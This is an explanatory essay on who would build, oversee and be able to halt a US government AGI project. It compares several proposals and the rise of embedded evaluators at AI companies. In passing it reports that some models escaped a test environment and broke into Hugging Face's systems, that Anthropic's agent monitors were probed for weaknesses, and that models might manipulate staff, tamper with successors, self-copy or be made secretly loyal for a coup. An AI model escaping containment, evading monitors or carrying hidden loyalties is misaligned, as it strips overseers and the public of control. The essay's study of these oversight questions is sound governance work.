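Trump created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 through an executive order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission is meant to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, use them to train AI models, and speed up research with AI agents. The order made the energy secretary responsible for the mission and let him put a political appointee in charge of daily operations. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, took that job.

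The order partly separates technical and policy authority. The energy secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific problems for the mission, and the President's science adviser then reviewed the list with other agencies. So the department that builds the system proposes its uses, and a White House official can change them. But the mission relies on existing law and whatever money Congress provides. Companies take part by agreement, and the order gave the department no control over their own models.

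Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its leader. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is another of its heads, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force is supposed to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, but Trump did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

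A social media post cannot create legal powers, so the members start with only the powers of their own offices. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and the trade commission can sue companies for deceiving customers or stifling competition. But none of these offices can require a company to ask permission before it trains a model.

Neither the Genesis Mission nor the Super Intelligence Force is known to be a project to build AGI.

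### Plans modelled on the Manhattan Project

In a few sentences of its long annual report of November 2024, the US-China Commission urged Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and top priority for their supplies. Congress would decide whether to build AGI, and the companies would build it. The Commission did not say who would run the programme, decide how to use the result, or decide when to stop.

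Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already predicted such a programme in *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). His main claim was that the government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong. He expected the leading companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. They might not become government employees, because the government might deal with the merged companies as the Defense Department does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

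Aschenbrenner wanted the government in charge mainly because, he argued, only the state could protect the models from Chinese spies and only the state had a "sane chain of command". He thought no chief executive should have sole command of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), just as none should command the nuclear arsenal. Courts, laws and military norms have restrained the government's use of nuclear weapons for decades, and he trusted them more than any company's board.

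Those institutions restrain the use of a weapon that already exists. In the Manhattan Project, the builders did much of their policymaking before the weapon existed, and Aschenbrenner does not explain who would be in the chain of command at that stage, leaving such organisational details as "a story for another day". He imagines a week in which tests of a model's alignment look ambiguous while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. Someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. The engineers would understand the tests and the intelligence officers the reports, but neither group would have the right to decide how much of one danger to accept in order to reduce the other.

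### An AI czar above a general

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, did name some of the officials who would be in charge. Its early 2025 memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, proposed running several AGI projects at once, including a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington. The President's "AI Czar" would oversee the cluster project and a general would lead it, as in Operation Warp Speed. This clearly separates policy authority, held by the czar, from the general's authority over delivery.

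However, the plan has no equivalent of Warp Speed's chief scientist or of the FDA. No independent body would decide whether a model was fit for use, so the general's own staff would probably supply most of the evidence for that decision.

The think tank also wanted a six-month steering committee of well-known technologists, modeled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, to report directly to the President. Vannevar Bush chaired the 1940 committee, which gave him the access to Roosevelt that later made him a policymaker. The new committee would probably include people from the AI companies. A team of strategists would report to the Vice President's office, and the National Security Council would prepare ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems. The President could then get advice from four sources, which is better than depending on the builders alone. But the think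 tank offered no rule for settling disagreements between them and gave nobody the specific job of deciding when to stop.

### An Apollo programme for AI

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, wanted a civilian programme. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argued that a secret military project would concentrate power and lose public trust. They pointed to nuclear energy, which in their view never escaped its association with the bomb despite causing few deaths in the United States.

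Besides building a model, their programme would pay for power plants, scientific data, safety research and types of AI that companies neglect. It would also set up local offices, like those that advise farmers, to help small businesses use AI. The programme's openness could be a useful check on the builders, because outside scientists could examine the work without waiting for permission, unlike the physicists who studied missile defence, who had to wait for the Pentagon's.

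Chessen and Martell proposed no head, no board and no process for making decisions. Apollo had a leader, James Webb, and a single goal that was easy to check. A programme with seven objectives could easily succeed at some and fail at others, and its managers would have a lot of freedom to choose which ones counted. An overseer would need a way to set priorities among the objectives.

### An international project with weighted votes

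The philosopher William MacAskill specified in the most detail who could vote on what. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposed an organisation modelled on Intelsat, the treaty body that once ran the world's communications satellites. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban the largest training runs outside the project. MacAskill called the plan tentative and expected many of its details to be wrong.

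The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that obeyed the rules, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals who bought shares could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

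The draft treaty that MacAskill attached omits that second condition, which would be easy to restore. Its absence could defeat the purpose. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and could make even the major decisions alone.

The major decisions include which company does the work, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also include limits on the values the builders give the AI, for example to prevent it from being loyal to one country or one person. Governments would thus keep the choice of contractor, which normally belongs to delivery authority, and the limits on the AI's values, a policy decision that is very easy to leave to engineers. The list does not include starting or pausing a training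 run, and MacAskill does not specify whether "deploy" covers internal deployment. If decisions about training runs and internal deployment need only a simple majority, the United States would control them.

The other founders would have some physical protection. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them so that six founders had to cooperate to use them. It is unclear whether one leader could use the switches alone. If so, the prime minister of New Zealand could shut down a data centre in Texas. That would be a strong check on American power, and might be a good reason for the United States not to join.

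### The alternative of a regulated company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposed that one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. Each company would stay in charge of its products, customers and prices. Its government could block a product or shut down work on more advanced models until the company met government standards, but would promise not to nationalise the company.

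This would give the company the authority to build and much of the policy authority, and leave the government with a veto. Bostrom considers it an advantage that this is fairly close to the present arrangement, because nobody would have to invent a new institution in a hurry. He also objects that a nationalised American project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who live outside the United States. Under his proposal, foreigners could gain some influence by buying shares in the company.

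Shareholders' influence would depend on the type of share they held. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary share has one vote and a special share, which might go to founders, has 1,000. If one share in every thousand were a special share held by founders and the public held the rest as ordinary shares, the founders would have 1,000 votes for every 999 held by the public. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread votes widely, but existing owners would have strong reason to bargain for a similar arrangement.

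Speed is a bigger difficulty for a government that has only a veto. Bostrom thinks AI could advance too quickly for ordinary regulation, and that company leaders would then need as much discretion as field commanders. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials inside the company, an oversight board or, at the extreme, a partnership between company and state. Each would bring his model closer to the government projects it is meant to replace.

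### A board that must agree before work continues

Hastings-Woodhouse focuses on how to make a government-run AGI project safer and takes no position on whether the government should run one. Her design is the most detailed of the plans on who would hold a veto. Its central body is an expert board, backed by Congress, that would set the acceptable level of risk.

Civilians would lead the board. One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the plants that make nuclear weapons. The President appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The safety board can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department may reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the new board's decisions to be binding, like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

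She contrasts this with the Interim Committee of 1945, whose panel of four physicists could only advise. But the committee accepted a city as a target even though three of its full members were science administrators, so giving experts a vote does not guarantee caution.

Finding board members would also be hard. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies, and the project might already have recruited them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking to independent groups such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and to people who have tested weapons for the Defense Department. She would choose members for their knowledge of catastrophic risk in particular. In a survey she cites, most of the 111 AI experts had not heard of basic ideas about such risks, and familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how they judged the danger. Choosing members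 for this knowledge would therefore probably favor people who were already worried. That may be sensible, but whoever set the selection criteria would influence the board's decisions.

The technical teams would need the board's approval at four kinds of checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | What the board would decide |
|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Whether to begin the main training run |
| After pre-training | Whether to go on to the later training that refines the model |
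| Before internal deployment | Whether the project's own staff may use the model, and for which purposes |
| Before each expansion of permissions | Whether the model may have access to more systems, data or computing power |

At each one, the teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was below the board's limit. Approval would require a supermajority, as would resuming training after a pause, but Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the size of that supermajority. On a board of five, a two-thirds rule would require four votes, so any two members could block a model, and three members from one party could not approve it alone. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new test. The builders would bear the burden of proof, the reverse of Anthropic's draft bill.

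She doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Her rules would therefore delay AGI, which she accepts. If Congress passed such a law, it would be choosing caution over speed, the opposite of the "racing" that the US-China Commission recommended. Congress has every right to make that choice, but members might not realise they were making it if they thought they were voting only for safety checks.

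### Who could stop the work

Any technical employee could halt a training run through a designated colleague, a role that more senior staff would take in turn. Only that colleague would carry out the halt, and they would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the teams found the concern credible, it would go to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. If the problem was still unresolved by then, the board would decide whether to resume training.

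Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power. The project could instead let staff request a pause and have others review the request quickly. She thinks this would be riskier unless the project could rule out dangers that develop within hours or minutes.

Employees with less urgent objections could take them to a panel outside their chain of command, anonymously if they wished, and could appeal its decision. Such a panel might have helped Roy Woodruff, whose corrections to Edward Teller's claims about the X-ray laser got no further than the director of their laboratory.

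The President could order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis, but could not start a run that the board had refused. A determined president might try to replace the board's members. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without alleging any of the legal grounds for removal. Since that commission is one of her models, her board's members would need stronger protection against removal than the commission's members have had.

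### Keeping risk and rivals apart from the builders

Hastings-Woodhouse would have one team estimate the risk at each checkpoint and other people decide what to do about it. She takes the idea from a 1983 report, mostly about hazardous chemicals, in which the National Research Council warned that mixing the two jobs can distort estimates of risk. The council did not want entirely separate staff for the two jobs, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. She would separate them anyway and have them meet often, because fear of falling behind China could put so much pressure on the estimates. An internal audit team would check whether the project followed its own rules.

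As she admits, there is no established method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. The risk team's figures would rest largely on judgement, although they might look as reliable as a risk estimate for a reactor. Separation would remove one reason to bias the figures but could not make them accurate.

A geopolitics division, perhaps in the Defense Department, would track rival projects and plan for crises such as a rival's threat of war, Chinese success in building AGI, the theft of a model, or an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. If the United States paused because of a serious danger, the plan would be to tell China, preferably with evidence, and start negotiating a treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep this division strictly apart from the builders, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. The Super Intelligence Force combines these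 roles, because Clayton oversees the agencies that assess China's progress and also leads the effort to stay ahead of China.

The board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to this division and other officials. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes in a footnote that there is no clear line between technical safety and strategy. The board could test whether a model made accurate forecasts, for example, but could not determine whether leaders should act on them or how China would react. Its members might also accept more risk if they believed that a rival was close. They would also have power over the speed of research, because she wants to limit how much AI systems may accelerate the project's own work. She notes that a thirtyfold acceleration could require at least thirty times as many hours of human review.

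### The proposals and the five decisions

| Proposal | Whether to build | What it must do | How to build it | Whether and how to use it | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | Companies | Companies | Companies | Companies, within existing law | Companies |
| US-China Commission | Congress | Reach AGI; no further detail | Companies under contract | Silent | Silent |
| Situational Awareness | The government, with money from Congress | National security first | Merged companies | The government for military uses; companies later for civilian ones | An unspecified chain of command |
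| Special Competitive Studies Project | The President | Serve national security; no further detail | A general, under an AI czar | The President, with options from the National Security Council | Silent |
| Chessen and Martell | The federal government | Seven broad objectives; nobody named to rank them | Silent | Many public and private users | Silent |
| Forethought | Countries that sign the treaty | Members, with a two-thirds vote on the AI's values | A company that members choose | Members, by two-thirds for deployment | Probably a simple majority, plus kill switches |
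| Bostrom | Companies | Companies | Companies | Companies, subject to a government veto | Companies or the government |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | The government | Mostly left to the project's leaders | Technical teams, with the board's approval | The board for research inside the project; officials for strategy | Any technical employee briefly; the board; the President |

Of the six plans for a government project, only MacAskill's and Hastings-Woodhouse's give anyone in particular the power to stop it. The other four are short, and were perhaps written on the assumption that a president could always step in. Roosevelt could have stopped the Manhattan Project in 1944, once the fear of a German bomb had gone, but nobody was responsible for asking him to.

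## Whether the separation could hold for AGI

Most plans for a government AGI project assume that some people can build the system while others decide what it is for. The planners seldom defend this assumption, but the argument for it would be roughly as follows.

1. Building AGI is a different activity from using it, so different people can decide about each.
2. Political overseers can judge whether the builders' reports are true.
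3. The builders hand the system over before it has much effect, so overseers have a moment to decide on its use.
4. Overseers are more accountable to the public than builders are.

A government should therefore give builders delivery authority and keep policy authority for elected officials and their appointees. This division may fail in practice if any of claims 1 to 3 is false, and it could work but still be dangerous if claim 4 is false.

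None of the four claims was completely true of the earlier projects. Engineers at Los Alamos settled much of the targeting question, and President Carter could not check for himself whether untested warheads would stay reliable. The claims only have to be true enough for overseers to make the main decisions.

### Telling building from using

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is "not a bright line" between technical safety and strategy. Even a model that only makes forecasts can change what happens, since a government that expects an attack may act in ways that provoke one.

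Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, is a harder case. Suppose a project finishes a model that can write code and run experiments, and the head of research wants to use thousands of copies to develop its successor. Delivery authority covers staff, tools and schedule, so the head of research could reasonably treat this as a delivery decision, like buying better computers. But it would also be the model's first important use, and it would affect what the successor can do and how soon overseers must make decisions about it.

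The effect on timing could be large. Suppose the staff would need twelve months to build each of the next three models unaided, but each finished model doubles the pace of work on the next. The first would take twelve months, the second six and the third three, for a total of 21 months instead of 36. An oversight committee that met once a year would see the first model at its first meeting, but the third would be finished three months before its second.

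Real projects would probably gain less, because experiments also need computing power, which extra researchers do not supply. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the staff at the evaluator METR who assessed Anthropic thought it was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

A government could draw the line by rule instead of relying on a natural one. It could list research use among the policy decisions, as Hastings-Woodhouse does, and cap how much AI may speed up the work. This is a good answer, but somebody has to apply the rule. Overseers might allow safety research and forbid research on making models more capable, but a tool that finds errors in training code would serve both. The builders would have to classify such work many times a day. Overseers could keep control of those decisions only if they could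 see what the models were doing.

### Judging the builders' reports

Operation Warp Speed had an independent regulator with its own experts. Outside evaluators of AI have mostly tested models remotely before release, so they have learned little about what happens inside the company. In 2026 some began to work on site.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attempts. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several unknown weaknesses. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not run the model involved or look directly at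 the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September the heads of both companies promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI also published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before publication.

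Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and access to internal tools in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). In November, OpenAI named METR, Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the two organizations' terms.

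| Agreement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, ongoing | "Employee-like", in Anthropic's words | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot block a report |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
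| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models, training records and approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

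Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

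The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit, because builders would use those models to speed up research. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the terms it has described do not include giving them to any public official.

METR's work on Anthropic shows that access can still be valuable. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic's next public report, in August, described the speed-up of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement was accurate,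 but nobody outside the company could have told from it how close the speed-up was to a factor of two.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on material Anthropic had redacted, so the public learned METR's conclusions and how far to rely on them without seeing most of the evidence.

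*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR's unwelcome findings are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority to be there, while METR needs an invitation.

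Legislators can change that. Illinois now requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Charnock and colleagues note. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which is easier than judging whether a model is safe.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that better access would be enough. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, and a model that scores well on a test may have learned only to pass it. By contrast, the FDA could require a vaccine to prevent half of all cases because everyone knew how to count cases. Apollo has tried to narrow the problem by testing four specific claims at OpenAI, including that models have not tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use. One clear example would disprove that claim, but finding none would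 not prove it.

Overseers of AGI could therefore be better informed than Reagan was about the X-ray laser, though not as well informed as the FDA was about vaccines. A government project could give evaluators a legal right to enter its facilities, but it could also classify their findings and delay publication, as the Pentagon did with the physicists' study of missile defence.

### The moment of handover

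A model can do valuable or dangerous work as soon as its builders switch it on, whereas an atomic bomb had to be dropped and a vaccine injected before they had their intended effect. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks may arise long before release. For example, a model with unintended goals might tamper with its successor. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

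Overseers could create a handover where none exists. Warp Speed's factories made doses before the FDA had authorised them, but by law the doses had to stay in storage until it did. A similar law could forbid any internal use of a model until a board approved it. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small, voluntary version of such a rule.

Requiring approval before a model is used internally could work, but it would be harder to enforce than a ban on shipping vaccines, because shipments are visible from outside the building and internal use is not. One approval would also not be enough, because builders keep training a model and connecting it to new systems. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed capability, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set amount. In 2025, OpenAI's own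 rules called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, those rules would require six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

News between the scheduled reports would have to travel fast. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A delay that short would be acceptable in most emergencies, but perhaps not if a model were copying itself to other computers.

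Another difficulty, with no close parallel in the earlier projects, is that the product could advise its own overseers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the team estimating risk might use the project's models to make forecasts, if the board agreed. Advice on whether to build the next model would then come partly from the current one, which the builders had trained. Hastings-Woodhouse would protect the employee on halt duty by allowing them no contact with the model, but a president who read its briefings every morning would lack that protection.

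Presidents have long taken advice from people with a stake in the answer. Eisenhower got a second opinion on nuclear testing by appointing his own science adviser. An overseer of AGI could likewise consult a model from a different builder, if the government had allowed other builders to stay in business.

### Whether overseers are more accountable

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes a strong case for preferring governments to companies. It considers what would happen if AI improved itself so quickly that the first project to build AGI could dominate every other country. The project's governing board would decide whom the AI obeyed. In a private company, the AI might obey the largest shareholders or the chief executive, who could outwit or ignore the directors. Democracies have some experience of restraining political power, while corporate boards were not designed to govern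 it.

According to the same note, a government can watch a company within its borders and take it over by force if it becomes too powerful, but nobody inside the country has that power over a project the government itself runs. Forethought therefore prefers that a group of democracies run the project under an agreement that expires after a fixed time. If one of them turned authoritarian, the others could resist. Forethought says it holds these conclusions weakly, and they matter most if AI progress is very fast and one project keeps its lead.

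*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines a less extreme danger. Anyone who seizes a state today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt may fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do their work while obeying one leader. Builders could also make AI systems secretly loyal to one person before the armed forces adopt them, or a small group could keep exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at strategy or hacking. The report says that either a head of government or the head of a company might attempt this. It recommends rules against building such loyalties, audits to find hidden ones, and access to the strongest models for more than one group.

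A clean separation of authority could make such a coup easier. Policymakers decide what the product must do, so a president who asked for a personally loyal model would formally only be setting a requirement, and builders who had promised to stay out of policy would have to meet it.

Policy authority belongs to a whole system of government rather than to one person, so Congress could forbid such a model and courts could enforce the ban, but only if legislators learned that the model existed. Congress knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project while paying for it. Overseers are more accountable than builders only while other people can find out what the overseers are doing and remove them.

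### One project or several

The risk of concentrated power is the main argument against merging AI companies into one national project. With several projects, no single group would control all the best models, and officials could ask one builder to check another's claims. The rivalry between the CIA and the Air Force gave President Nixon real alternatives, but it also wasted a lot of money.

A single project would have advantages for safety. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could set one threshold for pausing, without fear that the least cautious American company would overtake the rest. There would also be fewer chances to lose control of a dangerous system. If five projects each had an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 per cent. But a single project that took five times the risk, because it was racing China or because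 no outsider could criticise it, would be no safer than the five.

The effect on security is also unclear. One project would give spies fewer places to attack and could afford better guards, but it would be a more valuable target. Pooling the companies' computers might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution, or it might alarm China into speeding up. The quality of the rules and the people in charge probably matters more than the number of projects. But a merger is hard to reverse, and a mistake about who should be in charge would do more damage if there were no other project.

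### Builders as a check

If overseers can abuse their authority, the people who build the system may be the last ones able to stop them. The builders would be the first to know what a model could do, and the project would need their work. The Franck Report and Szilard's petition failed partly because dissent had to pass through the builders' own superiors, so a right to object would do little unless builders could raise objections without going through them.

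Workers in other industries already have some rights of this kind. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US Supreme Court, in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), upheld a worker's right to refuse a task that he reasonably fears could kill or seriously injure him. This right covers only his own work and would not let him halt a project.

Some official dissent channels only ensure that leaders hear an objection, while others, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, are meant to resolve it. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the second kind for disputes about technical safety. Even where agencies forbid retaliation, fear of it has often kept people from using these channels, and whether whistleblower law protects those who do is legally untested.

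Contractors would probably make up much of an AGI project's staff, and the whistleblower law that covers them protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who thought a model had a 3 per cent chance of escaping within a year would have an excellent reason to speak out, but might struggle to show that the danger was specific. One proposal would instead protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

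Nobody elected these engineers, and critics of a builders' veto can point to Rickover and Teller, who were sure they were right and used their standing to get their way. Civilians have what Peter Feaver calls a right to be wrong, which includes the right to take risks that engineers dislike. Staff might also disguise sabotage or political protest as a safety concern. These are good reasons to deny builders a lasting veto. They are much weaker reasons to deny them the power to order a one-hour halt, after which somebody else decides, or the right to resign, refuse a task or inform Congress. A builder who refuses to put a hidden loyalty in a model does not take over policy by doing so, any more than a soldier takes command by refusing an illegal order.

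The builders may lose their power to refuse as models do more of the research, because the project will need fewer people and a leader could replace those who objected. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for stopping a coup inside the project relies on emergency shutdowns or military intervention, which would do little if the coup's leader also commanded the military.

### Whether nuclear comparisons mislead

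Much of the case for a state project draws on nuclear history. Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She thinks such comparisons are misdirecting policy, but she finds one partly useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. But no government has ever released nuclear weapons for general use, whereas an AI model may cause harm long after those decisions, through thousands of users acting without orders.

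Her comparison also weakens Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI belongs under the same chain of command as nuclear weapons. Copying that chain would give the president alone final authority over AGI, and this is the feature of nuclear command that worries people most. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to launch first, polls find most Americans uneasy about it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

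*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, that it is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, and one of the reviewed works concludes that the Soviet Union refused because the plan seemed to preserve American dominance. Plans for AI that preserve one country's lead may fail for the same reason.

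The critics are right that nuclear lessons which depend on physics transfer badly to AGI. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that no physical trace in a data centre would distinguish permitted computing from forbidden computing. The idea of a single decision to use the product also transfers badly, because a general-purpose model has no single use to authorise.

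Lessons about how officials and experts behave depend much less on the technology. The builders of bombs, submarines and spy satellites all settled part of the requirement through their designs. These machines have little in common, so the same will probably happen with AI. Overseers with only one source of advice struggled to refuse it, whether it concerned warheads or a railway. Lessons about secrecy are more disputed. Hatz cites Toby Ord, who doubts that even security as tight as wartime Los Alamos's would keep rivals far behind, since Soviet spies got into that project. She also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberations. The treatment of dissent in the Manhattan Project supports their argument.

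Mistaken fears about a rival can also drive any kind of project. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had pushed them to take too many risks. She sees a similar danger in the alarm of January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". Later analysis suggested that R1's performance could have been predicted from existing trends.
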